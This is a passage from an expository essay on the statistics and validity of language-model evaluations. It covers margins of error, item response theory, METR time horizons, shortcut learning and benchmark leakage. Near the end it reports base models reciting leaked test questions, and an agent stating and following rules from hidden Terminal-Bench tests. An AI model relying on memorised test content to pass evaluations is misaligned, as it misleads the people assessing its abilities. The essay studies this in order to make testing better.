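where r is the correlation between their scores. Since r is usually positive even for unrelated models, pairing is nearly always worthwhile, and it costs nothing if the tester has kept the result of each query. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than testers could otherwise detect.

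*Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises testers to declare a difference only when the two models' separate intervals don't overlap. This rule is too strict when both models answer the same queries. The intervals for A and B overlap a great deal, from 61% to about 72%, yet the paired comparison shows a difference.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

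n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ²

queries, where ω² is the variance across queries of the difference between the models' true pass rates. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to chance in each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per query. Miller's example has ω² equal to 1/9 and no chance in the answers, and needs 969 queries to detect a difference of three points. There is a slip in the example, however. It assumes that each model's pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, so about 730 queries are enough. If the models instead give one sampled answer per query, with a variance of 1/6 from chance, the number rises to about 3,600. Many benchmarks have a few hundred queries, too few to settle a three-point lead.

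### New queries or more attempts at the same ones

A tester who can make 600 attempts could run 600 queries once each or 100 queries six times each. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's examples, the variance between queries is 1/12 and the variance from chance is 1/6. These variances give the following margins.

| Queries | Attempts at each | Margin, in percentage points |
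|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 13.1 |

If new queries take no extra effort to obtain, trying a new one is always better than repeating an old one, because new queries reduce every kind of variation. Repeats help when the number of queries is fixed. With 100 queries, making four attempts at each instead of one reduces the margin from 9.8 points to 6.9, but no number of repeats can bring it below 5.7.

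Counting repeated attempts at a task as new queries makes the uncertainty look too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. Running more attempts reduced the wrong figure further but hardly changed the correct one. A tester can avoid this error by averaging the attempts at each task and calculating the standard error from those averages. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing data on how cells regulate their genes, does this with three attempts per task.

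New queries often do cost something. Let c be the cost of creating a query, measured in attempts. The number of attempts per query that gives the smallest error for a given total budget is about

K = √(c · σ_a²/σ_q²)

If chance contributes twice as much variance as the choice of queries, and writing a new query costs as much as running 50 attempts, the tester should run each query ten times. If she is using an existing benchmark, the queries are already written, so she should run all of them once before repeating any.

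Large benchmarks need few repeat runs to give a general picture. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran most of their models five times on 820 reasoning problems. They scored each run on a scale that adjusts for problem difficulty, and the models' scores spanned about three units. A single run typically differed from the average of the model's five runs by about 0.05 units, and the order of the models would hardly have changed if each had run once. But the largest deviation was about 0.30 units, more than the gap between many neighbours in the ranking, so they recommend several runs when comparing models with similar scores. All five runs used the same problems, so the result shows that random variation in a model's answers mostly averages out over 820 problems, but not how much the scores would change with a different set of 820 problems.

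Repeats are also necessary when the claim is about individual queries, as with pass^k. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. Suppose a model chooses between true and false, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across queries. With greedy decoding, the model always passes the queries where that chance is above one half and always fails the rest. Miller calculates that this triples the variance between queries, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the queries cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also change the average score, so the tester would be measuring the model under different conditions.

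For a benchmark built from templates, adding templates reduces uncertainty much more than adding problems per template. With the correlation that Qiu found on GSM-Symbolic, doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%, while doubling the number of templates would lower it by about 29%.

### Which queries the interval covers

An interval applies only to the population from which the tester drew her queries. If she runs all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, the choice of pairs adds no uncertainty to a claim about two-digit addition, but the result gives no margin of error for three-digit addition. Few testers draw at random from a population they could describe. Many use existing questions or keep only those that earlier models got wrong. The interval then applies to other queries collected in the same way, which may differ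 from those users will ask.

Some published intervals cover only the queries in the test. In Milletarì and Kundu's test of reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, the model's pass rate on the 98 retail tasks rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. They report a standard error of 0.8 points for this 3.9-point gain. Chance variation over 20 attempts per task would alone produce an error of about that size, so the reported error seems to leave out differences between tasks. It supports the claim that the model improved on these 98 tasks, but the uncertainty for retail tasks in general is larger because the effect varied between tasks. The observed pass rate rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37.

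The overall success rate also depends on how much weight each kind of query gets. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If users request the harder task three times as often, the agent's overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. If they request both equally often, the same agent's rate is 50%.

Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A passes 90% of arithmetic queries and 30% of word problems, while model B passes 70% and 60%. A leads 75% to 67.5% if arithmetic gets three quarters of the weight, but B leads 65% to 60% if the two types of query are weighted equally.

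Testers sometimes give some tasks more weight than others without noticing. Qiu drew software projects from SWE-bench Verified with equal probability, although some contain many more tasks than others. The average score was three to four points below the score on all 500 tasks, because small projects counted for more than their share of the tasks. Drawing more tasks the same way would have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

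The subtask weights should come from the claim being tested. A company can use the mix of requests it expects from customers, while a researcher with no particular use in mind can weight every subtask equally and also report the separate scores. If subtask j has weight w_j and standard error SE_j, and the subtasks use separate queries, the standard error of the total is √(Σ w_j² SE_j²). A subtask with half the weight and only ten queries can therefore account for most of the error, in which case adding queries to that subtask reduces the error most.

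## Inferring an underlying ability from a pattern of scores

A margin of error shows how precisely a test has measured a model's success rate, but not what that rate implies about the model's abilities. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability relies on a *theory of capability*, an account of how abilities produce scores, though most testers never state theirs.

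Jo and Wilson contrast language models with software that detects a rare disease. The software has a clear purpose, so testers count missed cases and false alarms instead of relying on accuracy. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but detects no cases. The purpose of a broad benchmark is less clear. A single question in MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, may require recalling facts, understanding the wording and reasoning in several ways, so a higher total score doesn't show which of these has improved.

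A tester who claims only that a model passes 70% of queries like these doesn't need a theory of hidden abilities. Jo and Wilson's argument applies when the tester also claims that the model is good at reasoning, or better at it than another model.

### Classical test theory

The theory behind nearly every benchmark dates from the early twentieth century. In *classical test theory*, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

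X = T + E

The error in a model's score is zero on average and unrelated to the true score, T. If a tester gave the model many equivalent versions of a test, the errors would cancel out and the average score would approach T. In practice, the tester estimates T by the share of queries the model passes, so every query counts equally. Two models that each pass 60 of the same 100 queries get the same estimate, even if one failed only the hardest 40.

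### Item response theory

*Item response theory* takes account of which queries a model passed. It assumes that each model has a *latent ability* θ, a quantity nobody observes directly, and that its chance of passing query i is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ − b_i)))

Here b_i is the query's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The number a_i is its *discrimination*, or how steeply the chance rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 62% if it is 0.5. The tester usually estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that make the results of many models most probable. The scale has no natural zero, so she might set the average ability to zero.

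This is the *two-parameter* version of the theory. The simpler *Rasch model* gives every query the same discrimination. The difference matters when two models have equal accuracy. Suppose a test has two easy queries with difficulty −1 and two hard ones with difficulty 1. Model A passes only the hard ones, and model B passes only the easy ones. The most probable abilities are as follows.

| Discrimination of the queries | Ability of A | Ability of B |
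|---|---|---|
| All 1 (Rasch model) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hard queries 2, easy queries 0.5 | 1.70 | −0.11 |
| Hard queries 0.5, easy queries 2 | −1.70 | 0.11 |

Under the Rasch model, two models that pass the same number of the same queries always get the same ability. The two-parameter version allows different abilities because it adds up the discriminations of the queries that each model passed. A pass on a query with low discrimination counts for little, since weak models pass it almost as often as strong ones. It is tempting to think that A deserves a higher ability for passing harder queries, but the last row shows that it can get a much lower one. (With only four queries, each estimate in the lower rows has a standard error of around 1, so no sensible tester would rank A and B on this evidence.)

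Difficulty matters when models answer different queries, because passing half of a hard set indicates more ability than passing half of an easy set. Item response theory accounts for difficulty, which makes it useful when some results are missing. Patel, Rezende and McClain used a two-parameter model, adapted for partial credit, to score the 820 problems in GIM. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer in 2.3% of cases for technical reasons, and its plain average was lower than at the next setting down. When the researchers treated those answers as missing, the highest setting ranked above the next one. Treating them as missing is reasonable for a claim about the model's ability, but a customer who received no answer would count it as a failure.

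### Diagnostic models

A single ability can't describe a model that adds well and subtracts badly. *Cognitive diagnostic models* represent a capability as a list of separate skills, and the tester specifies which skills each query requires. In the most common version, a model needs all of them:

P(pass) = 1 − s_i if the model has every required skill, and g_i if it lacks any

The *slip* probability s_i is the chance of failing despite having the skills, and the *guess* probability g_i is the chance of passing without them. Another version requires only one of the listed skills, which suits queries that people can solve by more than one method.

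Jo and Wilson's example is 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. Suppose a model passes 3 + 4 but fails 3 + 4 − 1. Assume that a model with all the skills an item requires still fails it with probability 0.1 (a slip), and that a model lacking any of them passes with probability 0.2 (a guess). If the tester initially gives each skill an independent 50% chance of being present, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the model can add at 0.72 and the probability that it can subtract at 0.22. Its accuracy of one out of two would not show this difference.

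The result depends on the tester's list of skills. If she had left out subtraction, she would have had to attribute the failure to a slip or an inability to add. *Bayesian network* models also assume that some skills depend on others, so evidence about one skill changes the estimate of another.

### Seven models under four theories

To see whether the choice of theory matters in practice, Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the same results. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters. Four of the eight tasks were simple questions about words, such as which of two words is longer or rhymes with a third. The other four came from BBH and involved sarcasm, causation, film recommendations and the validity of arguments. The researchers used 20 rewordings of each question.

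Accuracy and ability estimated with an item-response model mostly ranked the models in the same order, but estimated ability sometimes separated models that accuracy did not. On a task about whether words belong to a category, one Qwen model did best on both measures, but its lead was much larger in estimated ability. It was equally accurate on the sarcasm task, but its estimated ability there was lower. Jo and Wilson attribute both results to the difficulty of the category questions.

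That explanation needs some care because the researchers estimated difficulty from the answers of the same seven models, so a "harder" question is one on which those models did worse. Seven models are also very few for estimating two numbers, difficulty and discrimination, for each question. The ability estimates required fewer questions than the accuracy estimates because an adaptive procedure chose the most informative question at each step. But that procedure can be used only after somebody has collected enough answers to estimate the difficulties and discriminations.

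The two theories with separate skills disagreed most about social reasoning. The tested models did badly at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their social reasoning scores. The network model included an additional skill, world knowledge, which could explain much of the poor performance, so it gave the tested models markedly higher scores for social reasoning. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could reach the wrong conclusion about what the tested models lacked, and the test results alone don't show which analysis is right. Jo and Wilson ask testers to state their choice on a short form, the Evaluation Card.

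### Errors that do not average out

All four theories come from research on people, and they treat departures from what ability predicts as random. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI systems are often systematic. A more realistic equation for query i would be

X_i = T_i + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + E_i

where only E_i is random noise. The other terms can bias the estimate however many questions the tester uses.

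Their results support this. A model's accuracy on the original wording differed from its average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model and the task. On the rhyming questions, for example, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average over the rewordings, while one Qwen and one Gemma model scored higher. Each task had thousands of answers, so random variation in the answers can't explain gaps that large. On the causation task, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one on the original wording, as did a smaller Gemma model, but averaging over the rewordings reversed both results. The gaps were smaller for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, reaching about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA.

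They also report that results on individual questions typically moved by 10 to 50 points between rewordings. This figure is less convincing because the models seem to have answered each rewording only once, at a temperature of 0.9. A model with an even chance of passing each version of a question would show a movement of 50 points through luck alone.

Jo and Wilson separate ability from the effect of wording by assuming that the effect averages zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. Without some such assumption, no amount of data could distinguish a weak model from an able one that does badly because of the wording. The assumption also defines ability as an average over wordings, as the success-rate definitions do. Someone who holds the existential view or accepts CAMA would instead look for the wording that works best, and could judge the same model more capable on the same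 evidence.

### The time horizon

Most people can't easily interpret an ability score of 1.7, so some researchers express ability in a more familiar unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

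METR's method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks that software can score, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks this wasn't possible or there were too few successes, so METR used an expert's estimate.
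3. Run the model about six times on each task, with a scaffold chosen on a separate set of tasks, and check the records for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success p to the human time t.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The chance of success is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this model is a form of item response theory in which the time a task takes humans stands in for its difficulty.

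The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had horizons of about 12 hours for 50% success and about an hour and a half for 80%. Halving the task length three times therefore raised the odds of success from even to four to one, which makes β about 0.46. On that curve, the horizon for 99% success would be less than a minute, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% implies little about dependable work. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

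#### What the number means

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, like freelancers, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

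A model with a two-hour horizon may have a much higher or lower than even chance of passing a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### Recent values

| Model | 50% time horizon |
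|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were still too hard for the model, and the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

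In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes both it and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to the news site The Information. Earlier growth was slower, with METR (2026) estimating that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023.

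The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon in programming therefore doesn't imply the same horizon in research.

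#### Criticism of the time horizon

The human times may be inaccurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast horizons grow, though an error that increases with task length would. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

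Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They re-analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, allowing the relationship between difficulty and log time to curve. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. The curve did better than a straight line at predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 of their measures.

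The correction mostly affects older models, since current horizons are well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the relationship to stay linear for tasks longer than the suite's maximum of about 30 hours. New models' horizons are now in that range.

They also found that, on a common scale, METR's published horizons closely match the abilities in their own model, and do so more closely than they match the corrected horizons. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than they measure the length of task a model can do.

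The choice of tasks matters more than any of these statistical questions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their models' use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. These horizons are estimates from an index of benchmark scores, not METR's measurements of those models, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about METR's own results. The gap is less surprising, since METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work. METR also expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude between fields, and in its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

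For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by METR researchers that found only a weak relation between human time and models' success at understanding videos, and another study with a similar finding for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A tester can still calculate a time horizon for such work, but a longer horizon may not indicate a more capable model.

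### Rating what each question demands

The time people take to complete a task gives it one level of difficulty but doesn't identify what makes it hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed rating each kind of demand a task makes separately. They wrote 18 scoring guides, one for each kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or working out what other people think. A language model used the guides to rate thousands of questions from existing benchmarks on scales that start at 0, for no demand. A question's ratings make up its *demand profile*.

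The researchers then used each model's results to build a matching *ability profile*. For each demand, they plotted the model's success rate against the demand level and found the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This resembles METR's method, but uses rated demand levels instead of the time humans take. It also resembles a diagnostic model in which questions can require different levels of a skill.

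Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 in logical reasoning and 2 in scientific knowledge. One question demands level 3 in reasoning and level 1 in knowledge, and another demands level 1 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge. The model will probably pass the first and fail the second. A theory with only one ability might give both questions the same difficulty and predict the same result for both.

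Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict from a question's demand profile whether a given model would answer it correctly. It was more accurate than predictors that worked directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that weren't in its training data. This is an important advantage over ordinary item response theory, which can't assign a difficulty to a question until several models have attempted it. The profiles can also show that a benchmark demands something other than what its name suggests, which is relevant to its construct validity.

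The predictions are better evidence for the ratings than for the 18 abilities. A random forest can combine the ratings in any way that fits a model's past results, without using the ability profile. The abilities are also hard to separate, because questions that require a lot of reasoning often require a lot of knowledge too. The language model that rates the questions could also rate incorrectly exactly those that confuse language models.

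### General capability indices

Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Like the time horizon, it uses a form of item response theory, but it doesn't measure ability in an outside unit such as human time. Nguyen and Fithian note that the lack of such a unit lets the index include many different benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

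An overall score can hide differences that matter to a user. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. When the score covers only software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The overall ranking would mislead a company choosing a model to write code.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more general problem. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that a new model is a big improvement, require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability provides this. For example, multiplying human time by a given factor doesn't represent the same gain in the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere. Rankings don't depend on the size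 of the units, so the problem affects claims about the pace of progress much more than claims that one model is better than another.

### Whether a fitted ability explains success

A tester calculates a model's ability, θ, from its passes and fails. If she then says that the model passed because its θ is high, she may only be repeating that it tends to pass. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

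A fitted ability, θ, can predict results that the tester didn't use to calculate it. The time horizon does so for programming tasks, and demand profiles do so for new benchmarks. But these predictions don't explain why a model succeeds. θ could predict success because it rises with a model's size and the amount of its training, even if many unrelated mechanisms inside the model produce that success.

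The worked example gives another reason for doubt. The same answers gave model A an ability of 1.70 or −1.70, depending on the discriminations of the queries, which a tester would estimate from *other* models. If item response theory fits, any large and varied group of models should give the same discriminations, apart from a change of scale. That answers the doubt where someone has checked it, but seven models are too few for the check.

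An ability estimate that fits the scores well may still leave out much of what determines success on a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian looked at models' repeated attempts at the same task. If the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human, about 60% of these sets of attempts would have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Tasks that take humans the same time therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given model.

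Freiesleben defends talk of capabilities even where nobody has found a cause, but points out that a model's performance on one kind of task doesn't cause its performance on another. So without evidence about the model's internal workings, an arrow between two skills in a diagram means only that information about one helps to predict the other, which is enough for a customer choosing between models.

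A developer who wants to know why a model fails and how to fix it needs to know what would happen if something changed, and some fitted abilities help with this more than others. Suppose that a model fails a chemistry question whose profile shows a high demand for scientific knowledge and a low demand for reasoning. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should pass once the prompt supplies the relevant facts, and a prompt that sets out the reasoning without the facts should help much less. She couldn't predict from a single θ which prompt would work. If she tries both and the results match the profile, she has partly explained the failure, because she knows which demand the model couldn't meet. To find out why it couldn't meet that demand, she would need to know about the computation inside the model, which can't be determined from a pattern of scores by itself.

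## Checking that success comes from the capability and not from memory or shortcuts

Accuracy and ability estimates count every pass, however the model produced it, so a model can score well without having the capability. It may have seen the answers in training, or it may use a rule that happens to give the right answers on the test. Adding more queries from the same source doesn't help much, because a model that passed the old ones through memory or a shortcut will probably pass the new ones the same way.

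### A rule that fits the test set

A classic study of shortcuts is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It examines *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". A model could get this right by working out who saw whom, or by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise.

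In the training data of MNLI, the standard benchmark for this task, 2,158 pairs fit the word-matching rule and 261 contradicted it. A model that followed the rule would have been right on 89% of these pairs. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care", so a model could handle them by learning another crude rule about the word "not".

McCoy and colleagues built a new test, HANS, to separate the rule from real inference. It covers three versions of the rule.

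| What the rule treats as implied | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The judges heard the actors resigned | The judges heard the actors |
| Any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept |

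For each version, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs couldn't explain a failure.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, one of the best at the time. All four did well on MNLI. On HANS, they were nearly always correct where the rule gave the right answer. Where it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. Scores that far below chance mean that the models were consistently doing something other than guessing.

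BERT may still have been able to tell subjects from objects. Other research had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction, and the models did better on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training data. Training on MNLI alone had done little to discourage the shortcut.

### Changing the question

CAMA's proponents see this experiment as one use of a general method. To find out whether an output is an attempt at a task, a tester makes controlled changes to the input, or *perturbations*. The output counts as an attempt if it meets two conditions:

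1. It changes when she changes something that matters to the task.
2. It stays the same when she changes something that doesn't.

The table applies this to three prompts, each of which can lead a model to output 57.

| Prompt | Output | With 24 instead of 23 | With "plus" instead of "+" | Attempt at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
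| Answer every question with any number from 50 to 60, chosen at random. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 52 | 55 | No |

The tester can also check the rival explanation that the model is repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that number to 61 should change the output to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" should make no difference.

A model that picks at random from the 11 whole numbers from 50 to 60 can meet both conditions by luck. It has a 10/11 chance of changing its output when the sum changes and a 1/11 chance of repeating it when the wording changes, so the chance of doing both is about 8%. With three rewordings instead of one, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,500.

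The perturbation also has to change the correct answer, not just the question. If the tester replaces 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, a model that adds correctly will still output 57. If she applies the first condition literally, she will wrongly conclude that the model isn't adding.

To measure the ability itself, she applies this test to many queries under each set of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail it and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose 160 of 200 outputs remain and 152 of them are right. The success rate is 95% on attempts, or 76% if the discarded outputs count as failures. If only 40 remain and 38 are right, the rate on attempts is still 95%, but the rate on all 200 outputs is 19%. The Wilson interval for the rate on attempts also widens, from 90–97% to 83–99%. Even the wider interval is too optimistic for all 200 sums, because the 40 that the model answered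 stably are probably the easy ones. CAMA's proponents suggest that when so few attempts remain, testers may need to look inside the model.

The test works less well for some capabilities than for addition. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so someone testing translation can reword only the instruction. That shows whether the model follows the instruction, but not whether it has memorised the translation. Even for addition, a model that has memorised the answers to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34 meets both conditions, and nobody can say in general how different a question must be before memory stops helping. No perturbation can distinguish two methods that give the same output on every input.

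### Questions the model has seen

A model's ability to recite a test is the most direct evidence that it has seen the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four base models, which have had no training as assistants, by giving each one a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, though none of them appeared in the prompt. It also reproduced a typing error. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

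| Base model | HumanEval leaked (programming) | OpenBookQA leaked (science) | GSM8K leaked (mathematics) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

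The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it can understate a model's ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. Since 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, it must have answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The same calculation gives 97% and 99% for OpenBookQA, and on HumanEval the model solved all six problems that had not leaked. Some of the questions counted as not leaked may also have been in its training data, because the matching rule was so strict. The leak therefore makes ERNIE's scores nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that ERNIE can't do the tasks.

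Testers who want better evidence need questions the model hasn't seen. According to Epoch AI, the makers of DeepSWE wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch for this reason. MaxxBench takes 89 of these tasks and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two agents scored lower on the changed versions than on the originals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The agents may have learned things specific to the original tasks, or the new versions may just be harder. Testing a model that could not have trained on the originals would help separate these explanations.

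What agents write while they work can be more revealing. Terminal-Bench grades agents with tests that they can't see. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules found only in these hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, it could list the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model that knows about choirs might guess sensible ranges, so this example is weak evidence by itself. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence. They used the behavioural test, editing a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. The edit should have changed the model's output, but the model kept following the old rule.

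Memory can also affect a model's answer when the model has all the information it needs. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names in documents with invented ones and asked questions that required reasoning about the text. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. On questions about arithmetic and time, the significant drops ranged from about 4% to 16%, so familiarity helped the models but accounted for only a small part of their success.

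### Telling shortcuts from memory

A model that can still answer a question after a tester has removed most of its content must be using something other than the full meaning. It might recognise the question, or it might use a clue that remains. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested which explanation was right for eight current language models, returning to the task that McCoy and colleagues had studied. They removed all the nouns from the sentence pairs and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

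R = 100 × (s_changed − c) / (s_original − c)

Here c is the score from guessing, and the other terms are the scores on the changed and original pairs. On MNLI, the seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their advantage. On ANLI, a later benchmark whose writers tried to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%.

Two findings count against memory as the explanation, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. In the public training data of one family of models, the researchers found the premises of only 21% of the pairs in MNLI, compared with about 70% of the pairs in two of ANLI's three parts. Pairs whose premises appeared in that data were also no easier to answer without nouns than the others.

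The researchers then built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated the style of MNLI, where contradictions often contain words like "not", while others avoided such clues.

| What the models saw | Advantage kept, MNLI style | Advantage kept, no clues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

No model could have memorised these pairs, yet every model did better without nouns when the pairs were in MNLI's style. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed the small words that carry the clues. Shortcuts, not memory, explain both results. The exact percentages are uncertain because only one volunteer checked most of the pairs and the two styles differed in length.

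The models also got 93% to 98% of the *intact* pairs without clues right, so unlike BERT in 2019, they could draw the inference when no shortcut was available. A shortcut in a benchmark is therefore a reason to distrust its scores, but the model may still have the capability.

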